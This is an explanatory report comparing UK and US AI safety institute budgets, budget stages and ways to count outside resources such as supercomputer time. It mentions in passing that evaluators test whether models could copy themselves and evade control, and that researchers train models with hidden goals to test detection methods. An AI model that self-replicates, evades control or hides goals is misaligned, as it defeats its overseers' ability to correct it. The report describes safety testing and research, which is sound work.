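# Government AI safety capacity that safety institute budgets do not show

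## What a safety institute's budget records

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, study their risks and advise the rest of government. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and several other countries followed. People usually compare the institutes by budget line, the sum that a government publishes as a body's own funding for a year. By that measure the institutes look tiny beside public spending on AI, which is why people often cite their budgets to argue that governments neglect AI safety.

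A safety institute's budget records what the institute itself pays for. Safety capacity is broader and consists of the people, computing, access and knowledge that a government can use to find, measure or reduce risks from AI systems. Much of it comes from other budgets or from companies. The published figures are hard to interpret even as records of institutes' own spending, so they need clarifying before anyone adds other capacity to them.

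### The two institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). An early government notice, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, said its goal was to test the most advanced AI systems, which is still its main work. AISI runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, both before and after companies release their models. For instance, its researchers test how much a model could help with a cyber attack, or whether it could copy itself and evade attempts to control it. They also look for remedies, fund outside researchers and brief policymakers in the UK and allied governments. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had more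 than 100 technical staff.

AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but its leaders have ties to other parts of government. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

The American body is a level deeper in government. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its present name in autumn 2026, so most documents about its money use an older name.

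According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the main point of contact in government for companies that want their systems tested. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards. For much of this it coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Classified testing is left to bodies with their own budgets, so CAISSI's budget does not show the money spent on it.

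A safety institute's budget does not show how skilled its staff are or whether anyone is obliged to listen to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) credits the US centre, CAISI, with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but adds that neither the rest of government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that CAISI's new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

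People use budgets to measure government AI safety capacity mostly because the figures are available. Governments publish them every year, in money, while counts of tested models depend on confidential agreements and computing time falls under other programmes. Legislators also vote on budgets, so people who want more safety work make their case in terms of funding. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined more than two dozen organisations in a letter to the House Appropriations Committee (ARI, 2026). The letter cited the $55 million that Congress had provided for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for CAISI, and asked Congress to raise both amounts.

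### From request to spending

American budget documents use different words for money at different stages, and the figure for the same programme in the same year can differ at each stage. A request is what the President asks Congress for. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme and may name a sum for it, but provides no money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money. An obligation is the agency's binding commitment to pay, made when it hires someone, signs a contract or awards a grant. An outlay is the payment itself, which can come months or years after the obligation.

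NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows how these stages can differ. (The US fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.) The figures below are for AI work across the whole agency, which this report calls the NIST AI line.

| NIST AI line | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51.0M | $56.0M | $73.0M |
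| Obligations | $38.2M | $70.0M (planned) | $73.0M (planned) |
| Positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalents | 67 | 82 | 111 |

In 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI and obligated, or committed to pay, only $38.2 million of it. The agency can carry unused money in this account into the next year, and the leftover $12.8 million accounts for most of the $14.0 million by which planned obligations exceed the appropriation in 2026. Planned obligations for 2026 are 83 per cent higher than 2025 obligations, while the appropriation rises by only 10 per cent. This difference comes from timing, since total obligations and total appropriations over the two years are within about $1 million of each other. NIST's tables for the AI line show obligations but not the payments themselves, which may come later.

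Staff numbers lag in a similar way. A full-time equivalent is one person's full year of work. NIST wants 34 new posts in 2027 but counts them as 25 full-time equivalents, because it expects to lose a quarter of the year's work to vacancies.

CAISI, the NIST centre that tests frontier models, accounts for a small part of NIST's AI funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's wording for 2026, which provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to support the centre. NIST puts the centre's existing base at $11 million, so the two official figures differ by a tenth even before the centre is compared with foreign institutes.

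For 2027 the administration asked for $16 million more for CAISSI, which would bring its budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of new American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and published evaluations of frontier models. In *NIST Budget Update*, two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), gave the total as $28 million. Their total appears to be higher because their slides include in CAISSI's increase a $0.9 million inflation adjustment for the whole AI line, which the budget submission counts separately.

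The breakdown of that increase shows what a budget line pays for. Salaries and benefits account for $5.1 million, just under a third. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, equipment and running costs. The increase also includes $0.6 million for goods and services from other federal bodies, so the budget line already covers the help that NIST buys from elsewhere in government. NIST promised to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, compared with four without it. By November, according to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research.

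Congress has not enacted the $27 million request for 2027. On 1 September the House cleared a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps the government running until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). Such laws normally hold agencies near the previous year's rate, which for CAISSI is about $10 million a year. Appropriators had meanwhile been working on full-year bills. The House version covered in the June slides gave NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, close to the $729.2 million requested, but that total does not show how much CAISSI would receive. The Senate text was still a committee draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science*, 2026). On 7 December Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal.

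The funding in a separate bill is often confused with these figures. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee had unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Passing the bill would give CAISSI a firmer legal footing but no new money, because Congress would still have to appropriate the funds each year.

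British figures come in fewer kinds, and the main distinction is between a plan and the outturn, the sum a department actually spent. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the four years after that, enough "to maintain current operations". It warned that these figures, which cover only research and development budgets, were a guide and might not match the outturn. AISI's website gives £66 million per financial year and omits the planned drop to £60 million.

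Both numbers are already going out of date. Ahead of the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI but did not specify the period. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's budget line to £100 million a year.

The same Budget also funded safety bodies outside AISI's budget line. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The government is also spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab credits for using their models, nominally worth up to £200 million, or twice the government's contribution. These credits are an in-kind contribution, meaning the lab receives a service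 without paying for it from its own budget.

### One comparison, three boundaries

How much more the UK spends on its safety institute than the US does depends heavily on which US spending is counted.

In November 2026, the Associated Press calculated that CAISSI's $10 million was about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In July, Transformer had found that AISI had "almost six times" CAISSI's funding. Both calculations are correct, but Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISSI because it included one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology.

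The two also seem to use different British figures. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, one-eighth fits the £60 million that DSIT planned for 2026–27, and "almost six times" fits the older £66 million. The table applies both British figures to each American boundary.

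| Counted on the US side | US sum | Ratio, AISI at £66M ($88.6M) | Ratio, AISI at £60M ($80.5M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's 2026 appropriation | $10M | 8.9 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| Appropriation plus half the loan | $15M | 5.9 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Whole NIST AI line, 2026 | $56M | 1.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

The British lead shrinks from roughly 8:1 or 9:1 to about 1.5:1 across the rows only because more American funding is counted. It would nearly disappear if NIST's planned obligations of $70 million were used instead of its appropriation.

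A measure of present capacity can reasonably include the loan, because CAISI can use the money now. But the loan is worth less than an appropriation of the same size, because whatever NIST has to repay will come out of a later year's budget. A running total that counts the loan and ignores the repayment will therefore overstate what the US has put in.

NIST's whole AI budget line is harder to defend as a match for AISI. Some $45 million of it lies outside CAISSI and supports measurement science, benchmarks, guidelines and standards for AI in general, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. A lot of this work helps with safety, and CAISSI draws on it directly when writing guidelines with other NIST staff. But if the American figure includes the national standards agency's AI work, the British figure must include comparable work. The obvious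 candidate is the National Measurement System, the UK's measurement science programme, for which DSIT planned £131 million in 2026–27 without showing how much of it concerns AI. One could also argue for including part of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Either addition would make the British lead grow again, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the published tables.

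The first two rows are the better guide to which government spends more on a dedicated body to test frontier models. Britain spends roughly five to nine times as much as the United States, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate. Even this range somewhat overstates the British lead in testing, because AISI's money also supports research on how to align and control AI systems, while CAISI's official duties lean towards testing and standards. The financial years also differ, with the British one starting in April and the American one in October.

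### What these figures leave out

All three boundaries enclose money that a government has assigned to a named body or programme. On its website the AI Security Institute puts its £66 million in a list of resources that also includes computing, access to models and outside collaborations, and most of these have no entry in its budget. Five kinds of capacity fall wholly or partly outside the line:

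- Institutes can run experiments on national supercomputers that other programmes paid for, and AISI has priority access to a computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.
- Other agencies lend them staff, an arrangement that the British call a secondment and the Americans a detail, and the lender may go on paying the salary.
- Companies grant pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release.
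- Universities, research bodies and other partners do safety research that institutes can use, sometimes with grants that several funders share.
- Defence and intelligence agencies test AI systems for their own purposes and at their own expense.

Whether each of these really adds safety work, or only moves existing work under another heading, needs rules of its own.

All this bears on the claim that governments underinvest in AI safety, meaning that they spend less on it than some stated standard requires. The standard is usually a ratio. The argument is that governments put billions into AI but only millions or tens of millions into their safety institutes, so safety gets far too small a share. In July 2026, for example, the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), which is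 500 times CAISSI's yearly $10 million. The British ratio is much less lopsided. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI gets £240 million, or 12 per cent, of the £2 billion that DSIT received for the government's AI action plan.

Other people judge a budget by the work the institute has to do. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill to write CAISI into law, said its $20 million a year was too little for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment and admitted, Roll Call reported, that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs.

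## When an outside resource counts as safety capacity

A government's safety capacity consists of the resources it can use to deal with AI risks, whether or not it owns them. A supercomputer, for example, adds to a safety institute's capacity only if the institute can get time on it to run tests, regardless of who paid for the machine.

Spending is one way to get capacity, but the two don't always go together. The AI money that NIST left uncommitted in 2025 had not yet paid for any staff or equipment, while the AI Biosecurity Lab's free model credits add capacity at no cost to the government.

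Capacity also differs from authority to act, which is the legal power to make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. AISI and CAISI both lack this authority, and doubling their technical staff would not give it to them.

Capacity is also separate from results. In *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 55* (2018), FASAB, the board that sets accounting rules for US federal agencies, distinguishes the resources that go into a service from its outputs (the quantity of service) and its outcomes (what the service achieves). For a safety institute, staff and computing are resources, test reports are outputs, and a dangerous flaw that a company fixes before release is an outcome. Capacity is a resource, so counting it can't show whether an institute does its job well.

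### Five tests

Five questions help decide whether an outside resource belongs in the count:

- Purpose: do people use it to find, measure or reduce risks from AI systems?
- Additionality: does it lead to safety work that would not have happened otherwise?
- Control: can the institute direct the resource, and rely on having it next year?
- Double counting: does the same money, person or machine already appear in the total?
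- Symmetry: does the AI spending on the other side of the comparison follow the same rule?

A resource's purpose depends on how people use it, not on its name. A national AI supercomputer may be used mostly for drug discovery, while a cybersecurity team without "AI" in its name may spend the whole year on attacks by AI agents.

Additionality is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the resource. The evidence is usually indirect, such as whether the institute had planned to buy the same thing or whether the work had begun before the help arrived. If the institute would have bought the resource anyway, the gift still frees money, and the addition is whatever the institute buys with that money.

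An institute can control a resource it does not own. A written two-year allocation of computing time, for example, gives it more control than an informal arrangement that a laboratory director could end next week. If future access is not secure, the resource can still count towards this year's capacity, but it should be left out of forecasts.

Double counting is easy when public bodies buy from each other. If CAISSI pays a national laboratory for some of its work, the money belongs in CAISSI's total or the laboratory's, but not both. US grant rules are strict about this. Under *§ 200.306 Cost sharing* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a grant recipient can count in-kind help from a third party toward its own share of a project's cost only if its records can verify the help, the project needs it, and no other federal award has already counted it.

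Outside resources need to be counted the same way for safety and for other AI work only when an analyst compares spending on the two. If the analyst adds the safety share of a public supercomputer to AISI's resources but leaves the machine's other AI work out of the government's AI spending, safety's share of the total rises simply because of how the resources were counted.

A resource that has the wrong purpose or is already in the total is excluded. Weak additionality or control is a reason to count less of a resource, or to list it under a heading other than the institute's own capacity, rather than exclude it.

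### What a free resource is worth

A resource can be counted in its own units, such as hours or staff. Valuing it in money requires choosing one of three methods. Cost to the giver is what the owner spends or forgoes by providing the resource. Market price is what the same resource would sell for. Replacement cost is what the institute would have to spend to get the same work done without it.

These can differ widely, as in this invented example. A public supercomputer centre gives a safety institute one million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI processor used for one hour). Running a processor costs the centre £0.25 an hour more than leaving it idle, mostly for electricity. A commercial cloud company charges £2.00 for an equivalent hour, and the institute would also have to spend £300,000 to transfer and secure its data if it moved to the cloud. When the centre's machine is oversubscribed,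 other users would have paid £1.50 for each hour that the institute gets.

| Method | Machine otherwise idle | Machine oversubscribed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the giver | £0.25M | £1.5M |
| Market price | £2.0M | £2.0M |
| Replacement cost | £2.3M | £2.3M |

On the idle machine, the centre bears only the extra running cost, and the market price is eight times that. On the oversubscribed machine, the processors would have been running anyway, so the centre bears no extra electricity cost but loses £1.50 an hour in fees. The cloud company's price is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the queue at this centre.

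The replacement figure is right only if the institute would have replaced the whole gift. If it would have bought only 400,000 hours and dropped its less important experiments, the gift saved it £0.8 million in computing and £0.3 million in moving costs, or £1.1 million in all.

The queue also affects how much the institute's work adds to public research. That work displaces no other research on the idle machine, but on the full machine it displaces someone else's. If that was a university team's AI safety research, the country may have gained no safety research at all.

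Cost to the giver is the best of the three measures for assessing the claim that governments underinvest in safety, because that claim is about what governments are willing to give up. Replacement cost, preferably alongside the number of hours, is more useful for judging what an institute can do. Market price is the easiest to look up, but it can far exceed both what the giver gave up and what the receiver would have paid.

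American grant rules use a mix of valuation methods. eCFR values an employee lent by another organisation at regular pay plus benefits and overheads, which is roughly the lender's cost. It caps loaned equipment at its fair rental value, a market price. It values volunteers' hours at the rate the recipient pays for similar work, which is close to replacement cost. Such conventions change over time. An older Agriculture Department rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), left benefits and overheads out of the value of a lent employee, so the same work by the same person would have counted for less.

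### How official statistics handle purpose and gifts

Government statisticians have counted research spending for decades and have met most of these problems before. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international rulebook for measuring research and development (R&D), offers two methods. Statisticians can survey the bodies that do the research or work from government budgets.

The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), the manual's twelfth chapter, describes the method for budgets. Statisticians classify each programme by its primary objective, meaning what the funder mainly wants from it. The OECD gives the example of a defence ministry that pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military sites. Statisticians classify that funding as defence, even though the research concerns energy. Countries can record secondary objectives in their own systems, but the figures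 they send to international organisations use only the primary one.

The list has 14 objectives, among them health, energy, education and defence. It has no category for AI or AI safety, so government research on AI safety is scattered across the list. A health ministry's study of errors by medical chatbots would probably count as health, and an army's research on drone failures as defence. Research that universities pay for out of their general public grants goes under "general advancement of knowledge" by convention, even where it is relevant to another objective. Even a careful national statistics office could not produce a figure for AI safety from these categories.

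Some of safety institutes' work may not count as R&D. When a laboratory does both research and testing, the OECD recommends splitting its equipment costs between R&D and other activities. Routine evaluations of new models could well count as testing.

OECD statistics also leave out most in-kind support. If one institution donates laboratory equipment or materials to another, no money changes hands, and the OECD doesn't count the gift as research spending. Countries may compile the "market value" of such gifts separately for their own use. For rent-free buildings, however, statisticians may add an estimate of what the space would cost, as long as the owner doesn't report it as well. In budget statistics, the OECD excludes various other kinds of indirect government support because it knows of no proven method for valuing them, particularly across countries.

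Still, a national research total includes a public research supercomputer. The OECD recommends counting the purchase when the government pays for the machine, and then its running costs each year, less any fees from users. The statistics omit only the fact that a particular institute used the machine for free. Adding that institute's free hours to the national total would count them twice.

The United States also publishes cross-agency tables of computing research, and these do have a category for AI. The latest are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress. Agencies divide their programmes among 12 areas and report each activity under the area most specific to it. In borderline examples from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates this research, general research on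 machine vision counts as AI, but research on robots that use machine vision counts as robotics. Research on how attackers could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals also counts as AI, while research that uses AI to improve cybersecurity counts as cybersecurity.

A second table covers the AI-related part of programmes in the other 11 areas. NITRD calls the two components "Core AI" and "AI Crosscut", and began reporting them after an executive order required a standard way to account for AI research. For 2026 the administration proposed $1,834.0 million for core AI research and $988.8 million for the crosscut, or just over $2.8 billion in total. The National Institutes of Health account for 58 per cent of the crosscut, and more than half of their share is for managing and analysing large datasets.

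Neither table has a line for AI safety, though NITRD includes "ensuring safety and security" in its definition of the AI area. The National Science and Technology Council lists secure and resilient systems as a focus, including work to make AI easier to interpret and control, but gives no amount for it. CAISI's money is presumably part of the $47.8 million that the table shows for NIST's core AI research.

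CAISSI's $10 million for 2026 equals 0.55 per cent of the proposed core AI research and 0.35 per cent of the broader total, so the choice of table matters to the underinvestment argument. The broader total counts the AI-related part of medical data programmes as AI spending. To be consistent, an analyst who uses it should also count the safety-related part of other agencies' programmes as safety spending, but the tables do not show how large that part is. The core figure has a similar problem, because it includes an unknown amount of safety research by agencies other than NIST.

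### Four hard cases

An intelligence agency might lend an analyst to a safety institute for half of each week to design tests of whether models can help with cyber attacks. If the institute manages the work, it can count half a full-time equivalent, and the agency should subtract the same half from its own total. The OECD uses this rule for outside researchers who are fully integrated into a host's work, and recommends listing them separately from the host's employees. If the institute reimburses the agency for the salary, the institute's budget already includes the analyst. The loan adds to the institute's capacity, but perhaps not to the government's if the analyst would otherwise have done similar AI tests at the agency. If the agency can recall the analyst at short notice, the institute should not plan next year's work around the loan.

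Free use of a model, supplied by the company under test, clearly serves the right purpose and may be the only way to do the test. It is much harder to price. The list price would be a poor guide, because the institute is not an ordinary customer and the company may get useful information about its product in return. The institute also has little control over the access, because a company that grants it voluntarily can withdraw it. A sensible entry would describe the access (which models, for how long and on what terms) without giving a sum of money. The access is the company's contribution, so it increases safety capacity but not government investment. Credits for an institute's other research are easier to value. If the AI Biosecurity Lab would have bought some model time for its own experiments, the cost of that time is a fair estimate of the credits' value.

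A research council, a public body that funds academic research, might give a grant to a doctoral student who is working on ways to detect deception by language models. The work has the right purpose, and it is probably additional if the council would otherwise have funded a student in another field. But the safety institute cannot choose the student's topic or count on the student staying in the field. The student therefore counts toward national safety research, but toward the institute's own capacity only after joining one of its projects. Similarly, the OECD includes students whom a research body does not employ in that body's costs only if they work on its projects, and counts their grants when the body itself tracks them. For students on the payroll, statisticians must use actual pay, even if it is below the market rate. Measuring a resource by its cost to the giver can therefore greatly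 understate what a talented student contributes.

The last case is an army's test of whether its own navigation software works reliably in bad weather. The test measures a risk from an AI system, but its primary objective is defence, and an army that needs working software would have run it even if its government had no AI safety policy. The safety institute has no say in the test and may never see the results. The test fits best in a separate count of assurance for the government's own systems, meaning work that produces evidence on whether a system is safe and reliable enough for a given use. For symmetry, the other side of the comparison then has to include the army's spending on AI. But if the army's testers develop a method that also works on general-purpose models and share it with the institute, the institute can count the method as knowledge it can use.

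### The objection from shared resources

One could object that tests like these are too strict for real governments, which routinely share staff, buildings and equipment without working out who owes what to whom. The history of American accounting rules gives this objection some support. According to FASAB's *Inter-Entity Costs*, a 1995 standard required federal agencies to include free help from other agencies in their full costs, but only if the help was significant to the receiver, it was integral to the receiver's output, and accountants could trace it with reasonable precision.

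In 2018 FASAB dropped most of this requirement. Activities funded largely by fees must still record such help, but other agencies need to record only a few kinds, such as certain employee benefits. The defence department had told the board that its components constantly share people and assets, often without transferring the cost, and the board accepted that tracing all of it would be very expensive. The disputed costs were also well under 1 per cent of the total at most agencies.

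A shared resource can count by the share used, even if the institute does not own it or trace every hour of its use. If a joint testing team of 20 spends a quarter of its time on AI safety, five full-time equivalents count as safety capacity. The OECD recommends this approach for computers and laboratories with several uses, and suggests dividing their cost according to the number of research staff, time or floor space. For institutions that do more than research, it recommends estimating the research share with fixed coefficients and making these as public as possible so that others can review them.

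The small percentage in the American accounts is also of limited reassurance, because it describes agencies far larger than a safety institute. Outside help worth $1 million would be negligible in the defence department's accounts, but it equals a tenth of CAISSI's yearly appropriation.

Counting by use works badly for resources that matter mainly because they are ready when needed. The OECD notes that some research facilities operate only a couple of times a year, while their owners pay all year to keep them available. A secure laboratory that an institute uses for one week in an emergency would count as about 2 per cent of a laboratory, which understates the value of having it on call. The access agreement is better evidence here than the usage log, particularly if it specifies how quickly the institute can get access and which other users it would take priority over.

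## Time on national supercomputers

Computing time is easier to count than most outside help, because a supercomputer's software records who used each processor and for how long. AISI gets free time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of British public supercomputers that universities, companies and public bodies share. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government spent £250 million on the first stage and bought two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

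Isambard-AI is much larger than Dawn. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, a minister said that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia processors and Dawn had 1,024 Intel processors (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Isambard-AI ranked 15th in the world in November. The calculations below use only Isambard-AI because its size and cost are the best documented.

### Who controls the machine

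The British business department, DBIST, pays for the supercomputer Isambard-AI through the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), according to the acknowledgements in *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026), a weather-forecasting paper that used the machine. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI and built it with HPE and Nvidia.

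Most researchers apply to UKRI for time. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists awards of up to 10,000 GPU-hours for newcomers and between 50,000 and 1.4 million for large scientific projects. AISI doesn't have to compete in these calls. In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers guaranteed "dedicated compute access" to AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, a public fund that backs British AI startups. Each decides how to allocate its computing time. AISI already had a share of Isambard before this guarantee, according to slides from the *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), which also list the university and the research funders as holders.

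AISI says it has "priority access", which could mean several things on a shared machine. Users of Isambard-AI send their jobs to a scheduler, a program that starts each job when enough processors are free. Priority might only move AISI's jobs up the queue. It might also mean a reservation, where the operator keeps some processors free for AISI even if they sit idle, or a quota of hours to use over the year. The "sustained capacity" promised in the roadmap sounds more like a reservation or a quota, but the government gave no figure for it. Neither the government nor AISI has published how many GPU-hours AISI receives or uses.

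The guarantee now also depends on two departments. When ministers made it, AISI, UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit all belonged to DSIT. In July 2026 a new government broke DSIT up. AISI went to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the other two went to DBIST, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported. DBIST therefore pays for the machine and runs the Sovereign AI Unit, a startup fund that seeks time on the same processors, but it does not run AISI. AISI may not have lost any time on the machine, but the roadmap is a policy paper and not a law, so AISI's control over the resource depends on ministers continuing to honour it.

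### What an institute does with the time

One use of supercomputer time is running evaluations in bulk. An AI agent may fail at a task nine times and succeed on the tenth, so testers have to repeat each task many times. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the institute can run the model itself.

Even a small share of Isambard-AI would cover a lot of testing. If testers gave a large open-weight model 500 hacking tasks, with 20 one-hour attempts at each, the attempts would total 10,000 hours. If 16 GPUs could handle 32 attempts at once, the test would take about 313 hours, or 5,000 GPU-hours, which is half the largest award on UKRI's newcomer route.

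Training is far more demanding. Safety researchers often train a model to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, and then check whether their methods can find it. They also train otherwise identical models on different data to see where a bad habit comes from. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments that it learns from:

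operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations. A single GPU that sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 29,000 hours. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes 100 times as long, or 2.9 million GPU-hours. Five per cent of Isambard-AI for a year comes to 2.4 million GPU-hours, which would let AISI train about 80 of the smaller models but not finish one of the larger ones.

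There is some direct evidence that AISI's time goes to work of this kind and that AISI lets outsiders use it. Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, used Isambard-AI for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). (Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning.) The group says in its acknowledgements that the work was "made possible only by" the access that AISI granted. This is a fairly strong sign that the work would not have happened without AISI's help, even though acknowledgements tend to be generous, because a small group would have struggled to rent that much computing.

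A third use is studying models from the inside. Researchers record the activity inside a network while it answers a question, or alter that activity and see how the answer changes. For this they need the model's weights and enough processors to hold them. With open-weight models, a public supercomputer lets researchers study systems that are not far behind the frontier, at least on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

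### From £1.5 billion to a yearly sum

AISI says on its website that it has priority access to "over £1.5 billion of compute" in the AIRR and the exascale programme, the plan for a still larger national machine. That is 25 times AISI's planned budget for 2026–27, but it is a capital sum for machines that last several years and serve hundreds of other projects. ITPro's *Microsoft* described it as government investment in computing capacity.

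Some of those machines do not exist yet. The government has set aside up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it expects to start running in 2027. It will replace an older machine used for scientific modelling. Salmon notes that the present government and its predecessor have argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money.

On the generous assumption that all the machines were running and lasted five years, £1.5 billion would come to £300 million a year. A 5 per cent share of that would be worth £15 million a year, one hundredth of the £1.5 billion.

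The sums for Isambard-AI alone are smaller again. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a technical description of the machine, puts the investment at over £300 million across an expected five to six years of service. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* calls it a £225 million facility, so the higher figure probably includes running costs. The higher figure works out at £50–60 million a year, 5 per cent of which is £2.5–3 million.

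### The value of a share

Isambard-AI has 5,448 processors, which can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. The value of AISI's portion depends on the size of its share, which is unpublished, and on the price of a GPU-hour. The table covers a range of shares and prices.

The lowest price covers only electricity. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) reports that the machine draws just under 5 megawatts, or about 0.9 kilowatts per processor. At an assumed 25p per kilowatt-hour, that costs 23p per processor-hour. The next price, £1.15, is the average cost of a processor-hour if £300 million buys five and a half years of constant use. The last two are assumed commercial prices for renting a similar processor.

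| Share of Isambard-AI | GPU-hours a year | Electricity, £0.23 | Average cost, £1.15 | Rental at £2 | Rental at £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5M | £0.1M | £0.5M | £1.0M | £1.4M |
| 5% | 2.4M | £0.5M | £2.7M | £4.8M | £7.2M |
| 10% | 4.8M | £1.1M | £5.5M | £9.5M | £14.3M |
| 20% | 9.5M | £2.2M | £11.0M | £19.1M | £28.6M |

At £2 an hour, a 5 per cent share of Isambard-AI is worth £4.8 million, or 8 per cent of the £60 million planned for AISI in 2026–27. That would be a useful addition, but too small to change anyone's view of the institute's size. Even a fifth of the machine, valued at £3 an hour, would add less than half to the budget. To double AISI's resources at £2 an hour, the government would have to give it 63 per cent of the machine.

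These figures are a little high, because no supercomputer is busy every hour. If users occupy 80 per cent of the capacity, AISI's hours and their rental value fall by a fifth. The average cost of a used hour rises to about £1.44, so the public cost of the share stays the same.

The startup programme suggests what the government considers a serious allocation. A company supported by the Sovereign AI Unit can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, or 2.1 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Two and a half such awards would use about as much time as a 5 per cent share for AISI. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the whole programme at about £20 million a year. At £2 an hour, that is 10 million GPU-hours, or 21 per cent of the machine's yearly capacity, and the unit doubled the amount in June 2026. AISI's share might be as large as the startups', but nobody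 outside government can check.

Private gifts can be larger still. Nvidia has pledged computing worth $50 million a year to British academic safety laboratories, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

### When the machine fills up

The right price also depends on whether anyone else wants the processors. London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the AIRR's first period for the government. Salmon reports that it counted 414 projects at 43 universities and found enough capacity for everyone, but also early signs that new allocations, especially to startups, were straining that capacity.

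Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the startup fund received over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI would take 1.4 years to supply that much, even with no other users. The pressure on the machine is probably lower than these figures suggest, because applicants may ask for more than they expect to get and some would spread their hours over a long project. Even so, Isambard-AI seems unlikely to have much time to spare.

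AISI's hours therefore probably displace other users' work now. Some of that work could also have been about safety, since the applicants include makers of cybersecurity tools and the universities include safety researchers. AISI's priority also helps it most when demand is this high, because on a half-empty machine everyone's jobs start promptly and being first in the queue brings almost no benefit.

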